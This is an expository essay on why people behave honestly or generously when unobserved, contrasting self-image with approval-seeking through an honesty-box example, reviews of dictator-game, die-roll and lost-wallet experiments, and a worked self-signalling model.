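# Self-image and good conduct when no one is watching: how identity and reputation shape motivation

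## What is it to act from self-image, and how does that differ from working for approval?

People often pay what they owe, return money or tell the truth even when nobody could find out if they didn't. One family of explanations appeals to *self-image*, a person's beliefs about their own character and values. On this view, people behave well in private partly to keep thinking of themselves as decent. Adam Smith described an early version of the idea in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), and the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole began to formalize it in 2002. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews the large experimental literature that followed.

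The rival explanations are easier to compare on a single case. A traveller, alone on a country road, comes to an unattended fruit stall. A card asks £2 for a bag of plums, and next to it stands a locked honesty box with a slot for coins. Nobody is in sight, the farmer keeps no count of the bags, and the traveller will never come back. She takes a bag and puts £2 in the box. She might have done so for any of these reasons:

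- She cares about the farmer, who is now £2 better off.
- She gets some satisfaction from paying, whatever the £2 goes on to do.
- She has a rule, "pay for what you take", and keeps it for its own sake.
- She fears discovery. There could be a camera, or a neighbour behind the hedge.
- She wants to remain an honest person in her own eyes.

Stalls like this exist, and some do well. The radio station WWNO (2012) described a Californian berry farm whose founder says his stand has thrived for years on cash that customers push through a slot. Customers at newspaper boxes in Austria were much less honest. Pruckner and Sausgruber (2009), in *Honesty on the Streets*, put single copies of a 60-cent tabloid in unwatched street boxes and checked the cashbox every 40 to 60 minutes. People took 120 papers and paid something for 41 of them.

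The size of those 41 payments is informative. Someone who weighs the price of a paper against the risk of punishment should pay in full or not at all, but when the box showed only the price, those who paid left 16 cents on average. Adding "Thank you for being honest" raised the average to 38 cents, while adding a reminder that stealing is illegal left it at 15. Neither message much changed the share who paid nothing, which stayed near two thirds. Pruckner and Sausgruber conclude that some people have internalised a norm of honesty and will give up a limited amount of money to obey it, while others have not internalised it at all. That is a reasonable reading of a small sample, but a small coin is also enough to appear honest to a passer-by who hears it drop and cannot tell how much was paid. The appeal to honesty also may not work elsewhere. Schlüter and Vollan (2015), in *Flowers and an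 honour box*, tried moral appeals and legal threats at an unattended flower field and found no significant effect of either. Payments rose substantially when a sign told customers that the field belonged to a family, which looks more like concern for the seller.

### The terms

Paying at the stall is a *prosocial act*, meaning one that benefits someone else and requires the person doing it to give something up. *Social image* is what other people believe about a person's character. A person is *planning for approval* when she chooses an act because she expects others to approve of her for it, so she loses that reason once she is sure they cannot find out. Acting from fear of discovery is the same kind of planning, aimed at preventing disapproval.

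*Warm glow* is satisfaction from the act of giving itself, apart from the good it does. A donor who cared only about the total a charity receives would cut her own gift by a pound for every pound somebody else added, but real donors cut theirs by much less. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, accounts for this with a formal model in which donors value their own gift as well as the total.

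Bénabou and Henkel define self-image more exactly, as a set of beliefs with probabilities attached. A person does not know exactly how honest or generous she is, but prefers to believe that she is very much so. Because she is uncertain, her own behaviour can serve as evidence. She may choose an act partly because she will later take it as a sign of her character, which is called *self-signalling*. *What's Behind Image?* describes the resulting decision as a trade-off in which people act selfishly only when the money outweighs the psychological discomfort of departing from an unselfish self-image. The traveller might not accept a lower opinion of herself for £2, but she might for £200.

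A person can feel good after a good deed without having done it for the feeling. Wonderly (2023), in *On Moral Pride as Taking Responsibility for the Good*, describes Ada, who takes in a mother and daughter displaced by a hurricane. Ada helps for their sake and wants no credit, though she expects to feel good about it and does. So if a traveller reports a pleasant feeling as she walks away from the stall, we still don't know why she paid.

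Many experiments replace the stall with a *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much, if any, to pass to another. The recipient can't refuse or retaliate, so the dictator gains nothing from him by giving. In a *double-blind* version, neither the recipient nor the experimenter can link a choice to the person who made it. A single-blind version hides the dictator's identity only from the recipient, so the experimenter is still a possible audience.

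### What each motive predicts

Suppose the situation at the stall changes in one of four ways. In (a), the traveller becomes certain that nobody can find out. In (b), her £2 does a different amount of good. For example, the farmer's rich brother tops up each day's takings to a fixed sum, so her payment leaves the farmer no better off. In (c), she has an excuse, because rain has smudged the card and the price might be £1. In (d), she learns of the stall in advance and can take another path.

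| Motive | (a) No chance of discovery | (b) The good done changes | (c) An excuse is available | (d) She can avoid the stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the farmer | Still pays | Pays more readily if it does more good, stops if it does none | No change, unless the excuse carries real news about the good done | No reason to avoid it |
| Warm glow | Still pays | No change | No change | No reason to avoid it, and may seek it out |
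| A rule for its own sake | Still pays | No change | No change, unless the rule has an exception | No reason to avoid it, unless she wants to escape the duty |
| Fear of discovery, or planning for approval | Stops paying | No change, unless onlookers judge by the good done | Pays less if others would accept the excuse | Avoids it if someone may be watching |
| Self-image | Still pays | Little change, as long as paying still counts as honest in her eyes | Pays less if she can accept the excuse herself | May avoid it even when alone |

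Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me*, ran a version of (b). Each of 960 online participants had $2 to keep or give to a charity of their choice, which was also allotted $2. For every cent a participant gave, the experimenters cut their own contribution by a cent, so giving did not benefit the charity. Participants had to pass a quiz on this before continuing, and about half still gave something.

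Concern for the charity cannot explain those gifts. Grossman and Levy attribute most of them to self-image because the participants were anonymous and had hardly any social image to protect. But a person with the rule "give a little when asked" would also have given. Grossman and Levy can move from warm glow to self-image because they define warm glow as looking good to oneself or to others. Under that definition, warm glow makes no predictions of its own, and its row in the table can be folded into the two rows about image. Andreoni's broader definition also allows for a pleasure in giving that involves no thought about one's character, and Grossman and Levy's design does not rule this out.

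Excuses and avoidance are more useful for separating self-image from altruism and warm glow, and Bénabou and Henkel use both. On excuses, they cite a 2016 experiment by Christine Exley in which participants chose between a sure payment and a lottery that might pay nothing. When the sure money would go to them and the lottery winnings to a charity, they disliked the risk more than they did in choices that involved only the charity. When the sure money would go to the charity and the lottery winnings to them, they minded the risk less than usual. Neither steady concern for the charity nor steady pleasure in giving explains that reversal. It makes sense if the risk gave participants a reason they could accept for keeping money.

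In a study of avoidance, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let people who had already decided how to split $10 with a stranger take $9 instead, in which case the stranger would never learn that there had been a game. About 28% took the $9. A purely selfish person would have played and kept the whole $10, and a generous one would have played and shared it. Warm glow does not explain leaving either, because in the theory of Evren and Minardi (2011) someone who enjoys giving values having the selfish option open, even when she does not intend to use it. So the people who left were probably protecting an image, but the experiment does not show whether it was their image in their own eyes or in the stranger's. Bénabou and Henkel acknowledge that leaving spared people both judgements.

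The table therefore does not distinguish all the motives. Following a rule and protecting a self-image produce the same behaviour in (a) and (b). They differ in how people respond to excuses and chances to avoid the situation, but even there, a person whose rule has exceptions, or applies only when someone asks, can behave exactly like a person protecting her self-image. Warm glow and self-image also produce the same behaviour in (a) and (b), and in every case if warm glow is just the pleasure of thinking well of oneself. People moved by fear of discovery and people moved by self-image both respond to excuses and exits, so only (a) separates them, and only if they really believe that nobody can find out. A traveller who suspects a hidden camera will behave like one with a conscience. Several motives can also operate at once.

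### Praise and being worthy of it

Smith distinguished self-image from approval. "Man naturally desires, not only to be loved, but to be lovely", he wrote, and by "lovely" he meant a proper object of love. Wanting praise means wanting other people's good opinion, whereas wanting praise-worthiness means wanting to deserve that opinion, even if nobody ever holds it.

On Smith's account, a person finds out whether she is that kind of person by dividing herself in two. One half acts, and the other examines the act as an *impartial spectator* would, an imagined observer who is fair, well informed and has no stake in the matter. If she can sympathise with her own motives from that position, she approves of herself, and if she cannot, she is ashamed. A traveller who takes the plums and keeps her £2 can feel this shame without a witness. Smith claims that it can drive people to confess to terrible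 crimes nobody suspected them of, though he presents this as common knowledge and names no cases.

Smith also supplies a test that the table lacks: whether a person can enjoy approval she knows she has not earned. Suppose the traveller drops a button through the slot, and a neighbour who hears it fall thanks her for her honesty. The thanks give her everything she wanted if she was planning for approval, but should make her feel worse if she cares about being praiseworthy. Smith's own example is a man who bribes the judges in his lawsuit and wins, though the verdict is no evidence that he was in the right. Smith reasons that if people valued praise only as proof of their merit, they would never cheat to get it. Since even able and respected people sometimes do, he concludes that they also want praise for its own sake. He adds that how much of a man's good action comes from each desire "may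 frequently be unknown even to himself", so asking the traveller about her motives may not settle the question.

Bénabou and Henkel cite Smith's spectator as a forerunner of self-image. The two ideas are similar, but self-image is a belief that can be false, whereas Smith's wise man wants to actually be honest. A smudged price card doesn't help him unless the price really is £1, but someone who wants to think herself honest can use the smudge as an excuse to believe that it is. On excuses, Smith's love of praise-worthiness is closer to the row for a rule than to the row for self-image.

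None of this means that the inner judge owes nothing to outer ones. A human being who grew up in complete solitude, Smith argued, could no more think about his own character than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people are the mirror. We begin by judging them, discover that they judge us in return, and then learn to look at ourselves as they might. Later writers made similar proposals: the sociologist Charles Cooley wrote in 1902 of a "looking-glass self", and the psychologists Mark Leary and Deborah Downs in 1995 of a "sociometer". (Approval Reward, a brain mechanism that the researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed, belongs to the same line of thought.)

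In a separate survey, Pruckner and Sausgruber interviewed newspaper customers whose payments they had secretly recorded. Those who said they cared what others thought of them were 14 percentage points more likely to pay something, and when they paid, they left about 11 cents more than other paying customers. The customers had no reason to think anyone was checking. This is a correlation among the roughly half of customers who agreed to an interview, and people who care about others' opinions may simply worry more about an unseen onlooker. Still, it is what one would expect if private standards grow out of public ones.

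Self-image and social image may well share an origin, but they now differ in what triggers them. Acting for approval requires a belief that other people may learn of the act, while acting from self-image requires only that the person herself will know. The traveller can still have her reason for paying when she is certain that nobody will ever hear of it, even if she would never have acquired that reason without parents and neighbours to judge her.

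These two motives are harder to separate in ordinary life than at an empty stall, because people treat others' opinions as evidence about themselves. Smith thought that the less certain people are of themselves, the more those opinions matter to them. Poets, who can never be sure that a poem is good, suffer badly from critics, while the mathematicians he knew could check their proofs and hardly cared. A traveller who is quite sure of her honesty can ignore a neighbour's false accusation more easily than one who has sometimes doubted it.

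## Do people behave well when nobody can find out?

Researchers have tested whether real people behave like the traveller who pays at an empty fruit stall, mainly by letting them share money with a stranger, report a die roll that nobody else can see, or deal with a lost wallet. In all these settings, many people give up money they could safely have kept. How many do so depends on the task, and private honesty seems to be more robust than private generosity.

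### Sharing money

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than a hundred dictator-game experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money, and a little over a third gave nothing.

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1994, suspected that dictators in single-blind games were giving with the experimenter in mind. A student might hope for an invitation to the next paid experiment, or might not want a researcher to think her greedy. To remove both reasons, Hoffman and colleagues designed a double-blind procedure:

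- Fourteen dictators sat in one room, with a fifteenth participant acting as monitor. The monitor handed out 14 identical envelopes. Twelve contained ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two contained twenty blank slips.
- Each dictator opened an envelope inside a large cardboard box, kept ten of the items and sealed the other ten in the envelope. Every returned envelope therefore felt equally thick.
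- The monitor took the envelopes to another room and gave them to 14 strangers. A stranger who found only paper couldn't tell whether a dictator had kept everything or had never had any money.

Two thirds of the 36 dictators who received money left nothing, and 84% left $0 or $1. Two left $5 and one left $9. The $9 gift puzzled Hoffman and colleagues, though the instructions had used $9 as one of their two examples. In an earlier single-blind game with the same $10, about a fifth of dictators had given $4 or more. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give mostly because they care what others may think or do, and predicted that truly anonymous gifts would be rare outside the laboratory too.

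Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012), in *Big experimenter is watching you!*, found a different result. They used three standard games from research on generosity and fairness and changed only whether the experimenter could link choices to people. This had no significant effect in any of the games. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator Game Giving*, had also directly tested the idea that people give less when the experimenter can't identify them, and found no evidence for it.

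The studies most likely disagree because Hoffman and colleagues changed several things at once. Their double-blind dictators handled banknotes, while their other dictators picked a selling price from a chart. The blank envelopes also hid a stingy choice from the recipient as well as from the experimenter. And giving fell almost as far in one of their treatments without extra privacy, where dictators had earned the role by doing well in a quiz and the instructions described the game as a sale. Only 4% of those dictators gave $4 and nobody gave $5. Their offers did not differ significantly from the double-blind ones at the 5% level (p = 0.09). Barmettler and colleagues' null result doesn't rule out a small effect of the experimenter's presence, but their experiment varied nothing else and should have detected the effect if it explained most giving.

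The remaining givers don't seem to want the recipient's good opinion either. In another double-blind comparison, some recipients didn't know that their money came from a dictator, or even that there was an experiment, and dictators gave them just as much as they gave recipients who knew.

This private generosity is fragile, however. Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) note in *Hardnose the Dictator* that about 40% of dictators had still shared in earlier games with complete anonymity. When they used a double-blind procedure and also made dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions, 92% of those who had earned $10 and 97% of those who had earned $40 gave nothing. Giving also depends on what other options dictators have. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce Engel's work, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) found his results robust with one exception. He had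 reported no significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient, but they found a substantial one. Dictators who can take generally give less. If they gave simply because they wanted the stranger to have more money, an extra option they didn't use shouldn't change how much they give. It would if they wanted to avoid the meanest choice available, because giving nothing is no longer the meanest choice when they can also take.

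### Reporting a die roll

A dictator who keeps $10 breaks no clear rule. A participant who lies to get more money does, and Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, found a way to measure how often people do this without catching anyone. They added a task of a few minutes to the end of other experiments in Zurich:

- Each student received a die and learned that it would decide the payment for filling in a questionnaire.
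- Rolling a 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 paid that number of Swiss francs (a franc was worth about $0.80), and rolling a 6 paid nothing.
- The student rolled the die in private, with no experimenter in the room, and typed in the result.
- The instructions encouraged further rolls to check that the die was fair, but repeated on every screen that only the first roll counted. After a few rolls, no visible number could give a liar away.

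Nobody can tell whether a particular student lied. But if everyone were honest, each payment would appear in about 16.7% of reports, so a large departure from that share suggests that some students lied. Among 389 first-time participants, 6.4% reported the roll that paid nothing, while 35% claimed the full 5 francs.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate the share of honest people from the 6.4% who reported a zero payment. Hardly anyone would lie to earn nothing, so these people had presumably rolled a 6 and admitted it. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the whole group should include about six times as many honest people, or roughly 39%.

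They estimate the share of maximal liars, who claim 5 francs whatever they roll, from the surplus of fives. Fives made up 35.0% of claims, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance, a surplus of 18.3 percentage points. About one in six maximal liars actually rolls a 5, so only the other five sixths add to the surplus. The estimated share of maximal liars is therefore 18.3 × 6/5, or 22%. This is a maximum, because people who would lie by only one franc also add to the surplus when they roll a 4.

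The 39% estimate is not very precise. It rests on 25 people who reported zero, and multiplying their share by six also multiplies the chance variation in the die rolls. In sessions that tested higher stakes, two of 79 students reported zero at the normal payments and nine of 80 did so at triple payments. By the same formula, 15% of the first group and 68% of the second would be honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi reasonably do not conclude that tripling the payments makes people honest, since the overall distributions did not differ significantly at the 5% level.

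The table shows the percentage of students who reported each payment. In the double-anonymous sessions, the students took their winnings in coins from an envelope and returned the rest. Half dropped the sealed envelope into a box by the door, so nobody could know what any individual had claimed. The others left it on their desks, where the experimenter could match it to them.

| Payment claimed | If all were honest | First-time participants (389) | Envelope left on desk (140) | Envelope dropped in box (137) | Second participation (111) |
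|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 16.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 1 franc | 16.7 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 francs | 16.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| 3 francs | 16.7 | 12.6 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 francs | 16.7 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 24.1 | 25.2 |
| 5 francs | 16.7 | 35.0 | 29.3 | 32.8 | 52.3 |

A simple dislike of lying cannot explain the surplus of fours. A student willing to gain at most 2 francs by lying would claim 4 francs if she rolled a 2, but 5 if she rolled a 3. Only one of her six possible rolls would lead to a claim of 4, the same as for an honest student. A student who lies only when the gain is large enough would claim 5 whenever she lied. No mixture of such students would have more than a sixth of the group claiming 4 francs, but 27% did.

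Some of the people who lied preferred to report a 4 rather than a 5. A 4 probably did look less suspicious. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, 25 of them didn't expect any surplus of fours. But if people chose 4 to avoid the experimenter's suspicion, it should have mattered whether he could tell who had claimed what, and the two groups with envelopes behaved almost identically (p = 0.97). Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that students also wanted to think well of themselves, which may be easier after a partial lie.

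Modesty explains only a little of the restraint. Another 34 students could choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die, so they had nothing to lie about, and 29 of them took all 5.

Later research shows that the Zurich students were not unusually honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments of this type from 47 countries and found that participants gave up, on average, about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The first-time participants in Zurich gave up about 59%. They claimed about 3.52 francs on average, compared with 2.50 if everyone had been honest and 5 if everyone had lied to the full.

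Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond then tested a long list of possible motives against the pooled data and new experiments of their own. They concluded that two are needed together: people want to be honest, and they want others to see them as honest. Wanting to be honest can't explain the extra fours by itself, because it gives people no reason to prefer a plausible lie to an implausible one. And if people cared only about looking honest, they would have no reason to let their reports depend on their actual rolls, which nobody else sees, yet some evidently do. In a low-stakes version of the die task, a substantial share of participants even gave up money to look honest, by falsely reporting less than they had rolled.

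"Seen as honest" does not specify by whom. The audience could be an experimenter who knows the report but not the roll, or the person herself, if she is unsure of her own character or no longer clearly remembers which of several rolls counted. Bénabou and Henkel count truth-telling among the behaviours that self-image helps to explain, but the die task alone does not show which audience people have in mind.

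### Returning a lost wallet

Students in a laboratory know that somebody is studying them. Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and Zünd (2019), in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, avoided this problem by handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Research assistants took each wallet to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, said they had found it on the street, asked an employee to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the invented owner's name and email address. Some also held local money worth about $13. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner.

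Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the researchers also used wallets containing about $94, the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Members of the public whom Cohn and colleagues surveyed expected people to be less honest when there was more to steal, and professional economists did not predict the increase either.

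Concern for the owner must be part of the explanation, since losing $94 hurts more than losing a shopping list. The key helps to isolate this concern because it is valuable only to the owner. Employees reported wallets with money and a key about nine percentage points more often than wallets with money but no key. But the owner benefits from getting his key back whether or not the wallet holds money, so Cohn and colleagues looked for a further explanation of the effect of cash. They propose that people do not want to see themselves as thieves. In a survey, respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. On this reading, an employee who ignores a wallet can more easily tell herself that she was busy if it holds only a shopping list than if it holds $94.

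That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure anyone's self-image, and a person who follows the rule "do not steal" would also respond to cash. The employees also weren't entirely unobserved. The assistant had seen their faces and knew where they worked, and an angry owner might have come looking for his money. Cohn and colleagues found little sign that fear of being caught drove the results, since neither security cameras nor the presence of other people explained the pattern.

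Counting emails also underestimates honesty. Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China, where reporting rates had been lowest, and also checked whether employees still had the wallet. A similar share of employees emailed the owner as in the original study, but many who never wrote had kept the wallet safe for its owner. This problem weakens Cohn and colleagues' ranking of countries more than their comparison of wallets with and without money.

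### How much does being watched add?

If people behave well in private partly because they are used to an audience, even a slight reminder of an audience might improve their behaviour. Haley and Fessler (2005) tested this by displaying a drawing of two eyes on the computer screens of some people playing a dictator game. Of those who saw the eyes, 88% gave something, compared with 55% of those who didn't. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) ran a test similar to the fruit stall with the honesty box in a university coffee room. Above the price list, they hung a picture that alternated weekly between eyes and flowers. Relative to the amount of milk consumed, people paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. Rigdon and colleagues (2009) found that even three dots arranged like a face raised offers in a dictator game. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) cites this result as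 evidence of how socially sensitive dictators are.

These effects shrank as more data came in. Across the seven dictator-game studies published by 2013, with 887 participants, images of eyes did not reliably raise the average gift, but they raised the odds of giving something by a factor of 1.39, which would turn a 50% chance of giving into 58%. Northover and colleagues (2017) found no effect on either the size of gifts or the chance of giving in a larger set of experiments. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) estimate that images of eyes reduce bad behaviour such as littering and theft by about a third, but this estimate comes from only 15 experiments. A picture of eyes probably does little or nothing for generosity, and the coffee-room result is best treated as an early overestimate from ten weeks in one room.

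The failure of pictures to change behaviour is weak evidence about real observers, who can tell others what they saw. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 117 papers that compared more and less observable choices. People behaved more prosocially when their choices were more observable, but the correlation was only about 0.14. If half of all people did the good deed overall, that would mean about 57% did it when observed and 43% when not. The results varied a good deal between studies, and many of the "unobserved" participants were only less observed than the others. Still, the average suggests that most of the good behaviour in these experiments would continue if nobody were watching.

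### Do people believe that they are unobserved?

An experimenter can't make participants believe a promise of privacy, and some suspicion would be reasonable. Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a study by Pascual-Ezama and colleagues in which people rolled a die on a website and reported the result. The researchers could tell who had visited the site and what each person had rolled, so anyone who worried that the website might keep a record was right. About 40% of participants were fully honest, close to the Zurich estimate, and about 15% made up a number without visiting the site. Pruckner and Sausgruber also secretly recorded the payments of Austrian newspaper customers who thought they were alone.

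A subtler version of the objection is that participants accept the promise of anonymity but it does not feel real to them. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game* (2014) points out that outside the laboratory, people usually choose between helping openly and quietly not helping. Someone with food to spare can share it, and the recipient will know, or hide it, and nobody will learn that there was a choice. In ordinary life, people rarely give a stranger money while staying completely anonymous, and habits formed in front of others may carry over to the experiment.

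If participants were honest because they distrusted the experimenter, stronger guarantees of privacy should make them less honest. That did not happen in the Zurich envelope sessions, and Barmettler and colleagues found no significant change in their games. However, people who distrust experimenters may also distrust a sealed envelope.

Better evidence comes from people who have had a chance to learn that nothing happens to liars. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's study, 111 participants did the die task twice. The share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%, and the estimated share of honest people the second time was 27%. Some people may therefore have been honest the first time out of caution. Experience could also have weakened honesty by teaching people that lying was normal. Participants who had done the task before expected, on average, that 48% of others would claim the full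 amount, compared with 28% among newcomers.

But some people stayed honest. The 25 people who claimed 3 francs or less the second time had first reports spread almost evenly over the six payments, as expected if they told the truth both times. Honest people also roll fours and fives, so Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi scaled the 25 up by 6/4 and estimated that about a third of the returning participants were honest regardless of experience. Fear of discovery is a poor explanation for their honesty, because they had already seen that they would not be caught.

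People seem less generous when they do not know that they are in an experiment. Winking and Mizer (2013) arranged for a stranger to give casino chips to people waiting at bus stops in Las Vegas, with another person standing nearby who could have been given some. Nobody gave any away. Others at the bus stops who knew they were in a study shared about as much as dictators usually do in a laboratory. A good part of the giving in dictator games may therefore be a response to an experimenter who has clearly set up an occasion for giving, even when she cannot see who gives. This criticism does not apply to the lost wallets, because those employees did not know about the experiment either, yet they went to some trouble to return money they could have kept. The two situations also differ because the money in a lost wallet belongs to someone else, while a person given free chips does not owe the stranger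 beside him a share.

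## How can a private act change what a person believes about himself?

Self-signalling, in which people learn about themselves from their own actions, can work only if they are partly ignorant of their motives, either when they act or when they look back. If the traveller at the fruit stall already knows that she is generous, putting £2 in the honesty box gives her no new evidence of it. If she knows that she paid only to feel generous, she can hardly treat the payment as evidence that she is.

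### How an act becomes evidence

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people start out with this ignorance. According to his *self-perception theory*, as Bénabou and Henkel summarize it, people cannot observe their own attitudes, preferences and emotions directly, so they infer them from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. The traveller notices that she paid although nobody was there to make her, and concludes, as a hidden observer would for the same reason, that she must be an honest person.

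Bem's theory explains how people learn about themselves from an act afterward, but not why they might choose an act for what they will learn from it. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec offered an explanation in 2003, with a model in which people get two kinds of satisfaction from a choice. *Outcome utility* comes from what the choice brings about. *Diagnostic utility* is the pleasure or pain of finding out from the choice what sort of person one is.

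*A Response to Prelec* gives the example of a Calvinist considering one pleasurable sin. In Calvinist doctrine God has already decided who will be saved, so the sin cannot cause the man's damnation and, judged by its outcome, is worth committing. But he would also have to take it as a sign that he is among the damned, and he may abstain to avoid seeing that sign. A former smoker considering a single cigarette is in a similar position. It will do her little harm, but if she smokes it she will wonder whether she has really quit.

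Both cases are odd. If the Calvinist knows that he is abstaining to get a good sign, he shouldn't find the sign very reassuring. Bénabou and Tirole (2005), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, address this problem by considering memory. When the traveller stands at the stall, she may have a fairly good sense of how much she cares about the farmer and how much about her £2. A month later that feeling is hard to recover, and she has an incentive to remember it in a flattering way, but she can easily remember whether she paid. It then makes sense for her to judge her character by her behaviour, even if all she has forgotten is how close she came to keeping her money.

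Bénabou and Tirole built a general model of identity on this difference between motives and acts in *A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (2006), published in 2011 as *Identity, morals, and taboos*. They cite psychological research showing that people recall their past feelings and motives poorly, and often in their own favour. This makes the assumption plausible, but the predictions depend heavily on how often a customer forgets why she paid, which is unknown.

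### Identity as beliefs and identity as payoffs

Economists had already been writing about identity in a different sense. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, whose first paper on the subject appeared in 2000, treat an identity as a set of payoffs that comes with belonging to a group. Members feel bad when they break the group's norms. Suppose the traveller sees herself as a country person, country people pay at unattended stalls, and breaking this norm would feel as bad to her as losing £3. She will pay £2 to avoid that feeling, even if she isn't unsure about anything and whatever she will remember next month.

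If her identity is instead a set of beliefs about herself, the harm from breaking the norm depends on what she would learn about herself by doing it. A traveller who is already certain that she is selfish doesn't damage her self-image by taking the plums without paying, and one who can blame a smudged price card damages hers less than one who can't. In Akerlof and Kranton's framework, by contrast, the smudge matters only if the norm makes an exception for smudges. Bénabou and Henkel say the belief-based approach can also explain behaviours that could not arise if people knew themselves perfectly, such as avoiding information about their own values.

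The two approaches overlap. Groups help determine which beliefs about oneself are worth having; an army, for example, values different qualities from a university. Bénabou and Tirole also see their model as a way to derive the payoffs that Akerlof and Kranton take as given.

### Why a good self-image is worth paying for

Bénabou and Henkel list four reasons why someone might value a favourable view of herself:

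- It raises her self-esteem. Thinking of oneself as honest is pleasant, whatever follows from it.
- It gives her more to look forward to. Someone who believes that she cares deeply about her family expects more joy from the years ahead with them, and the belief is worth more to her the more relatives she has.
- It strengthens her willpower. A researcher who is convinced that her work matters to her is less likely to give up when it goes badly.
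- It helps her to persuade others. People find it easier to convince others of their good qualities when they believe in those qualities themselves.

A person may enjoy thinking well of himself because it raises his self-esteem and lets him look forward to his future. The belief can also be useful, by strengthening his willpower or helping him persuade others. Whether self-signalling does him any good depends partly on which of these benefits he gets from the belief.

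### The honesty box in numbers

The 2006 model has two types of person and a simple choice, so it fits the honesty box well. In this small version of it, the numbers are invented:

- 60% of travellers are generous and 40% are selfish. Each knows which she is when she reaches the stall.
- Paying costs 2. Apart from any effect on self-image, it is worth 3 to a generous traveller, who comes out 1 ahead, and 0.5 to a selfish one, who loses 1.5.
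- Later, each traveller gets satisfaction from her self-image equal to 4 times the probability that she then gives to being generous.
- With probability q, she has by then forgotten her motive and remembers only whether she paid. Otherwise she remembers her type, and what she did makes no difference to her self-image.

Generous travellers always pay, because they come out ahead anyway and nobody takes a payment as a sign of selfishness. A traveller who remembers leaving without paying can therefore conclude that she is selfish, and her self-image falls to 0. (If everyone pays, nobody is ever in this position, but Bénabou and Tirole assume that anyone who was would draw the same conclusion.)

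A traveller who remembers paying has to allow for the selfish people who also pay. If each selfish traveller pays with probability x, the share of all travellers who pay is 0.6 + 0.4x, and the generous make up 0.6 of that. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a payer is generous is

b = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x).

A selfish traveller who pays can therefore expect 4 × q × b more satisfaction from her self-image than one who doesn't. She will pay if this is at least 1.5.

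If selfish travellers always pay, x is 1 and b is 0.6. Paying is worthwhile for them if 4 × q × 0.6 is at least 1.5, so q must be at least 0.625. If they never pay, x is 0 and b is 1, because only generous people pay. They keep their money if 4 × q × 1 is at most 1.5, so q must be at most 0.375.

When q is between 0.375 and 0.625, selfish travellers pay some of the time. If they always paid, a payment would be too weak a sign of generosity to be worth 1.5. If they never paid, it would be such a strong sign that they would all want to pay. They therefore pay just often enough to make 4 × q × b equal to 1.5, which gives x = 4q − 1.5.

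The table shows one value of q from each range. The self-images are those of travellers who have forgotten their motives.

| Chance of forgetting (q) | Selfish travellers who pay | All travellers who pay | Self-image after paying | Self-image after not paying | Average self-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0 (nobody does this) | 0.6 |

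The average self-image stays at 0.6 throughout. At q = 0.5, for example, 80% of forgetful travellers have a self-image of 0.75 and 20% have a self-image of 0, which averages 0.6. Travellers who remember their types also average 0.6, since 60% of them know that they are generous. If people correctly account for how often selfish travellers pay, their self-image is accurate on average.

When all the selfish travellers pay, one who later forgets her motive thinks there is a 60% chance that she is generous, the same as if she had never come to the stall. She gives up 1.5 only to keep that estimate from falling to 0%. When half of them pay (q = 0.5), a selfish traveller who pays and forgets her motive raises her estimate to 75%, but the estimates of those who don't pay fall to 0%.

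As a group, the travellers would be better off with perfect memories, because the selfish ones would keep their money and the average self-image would be the same. Bénabou and Tirole show more generally that making people's beliefs easier to influence never leaves them better off as a group if they value self-image because it is pleasant or gives them more to look forward to. It can leave them better off if they need a good self-image for willpower, because some of them will then persevere with things that are worth doing. Neither calculation includes the farmer's gain from the travellers' forgetfulness.

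A selfish traveller should also pay less often if she keeps a candid diary, or has a friend who will remind her how tempted she was, because a reminder lowers q. If she were paying out of concern for the farmer, or following a rule about paying for what she takes, the diary would give her no reason to pay less. This prediction could therefore help to distinguish self-image from those motives.

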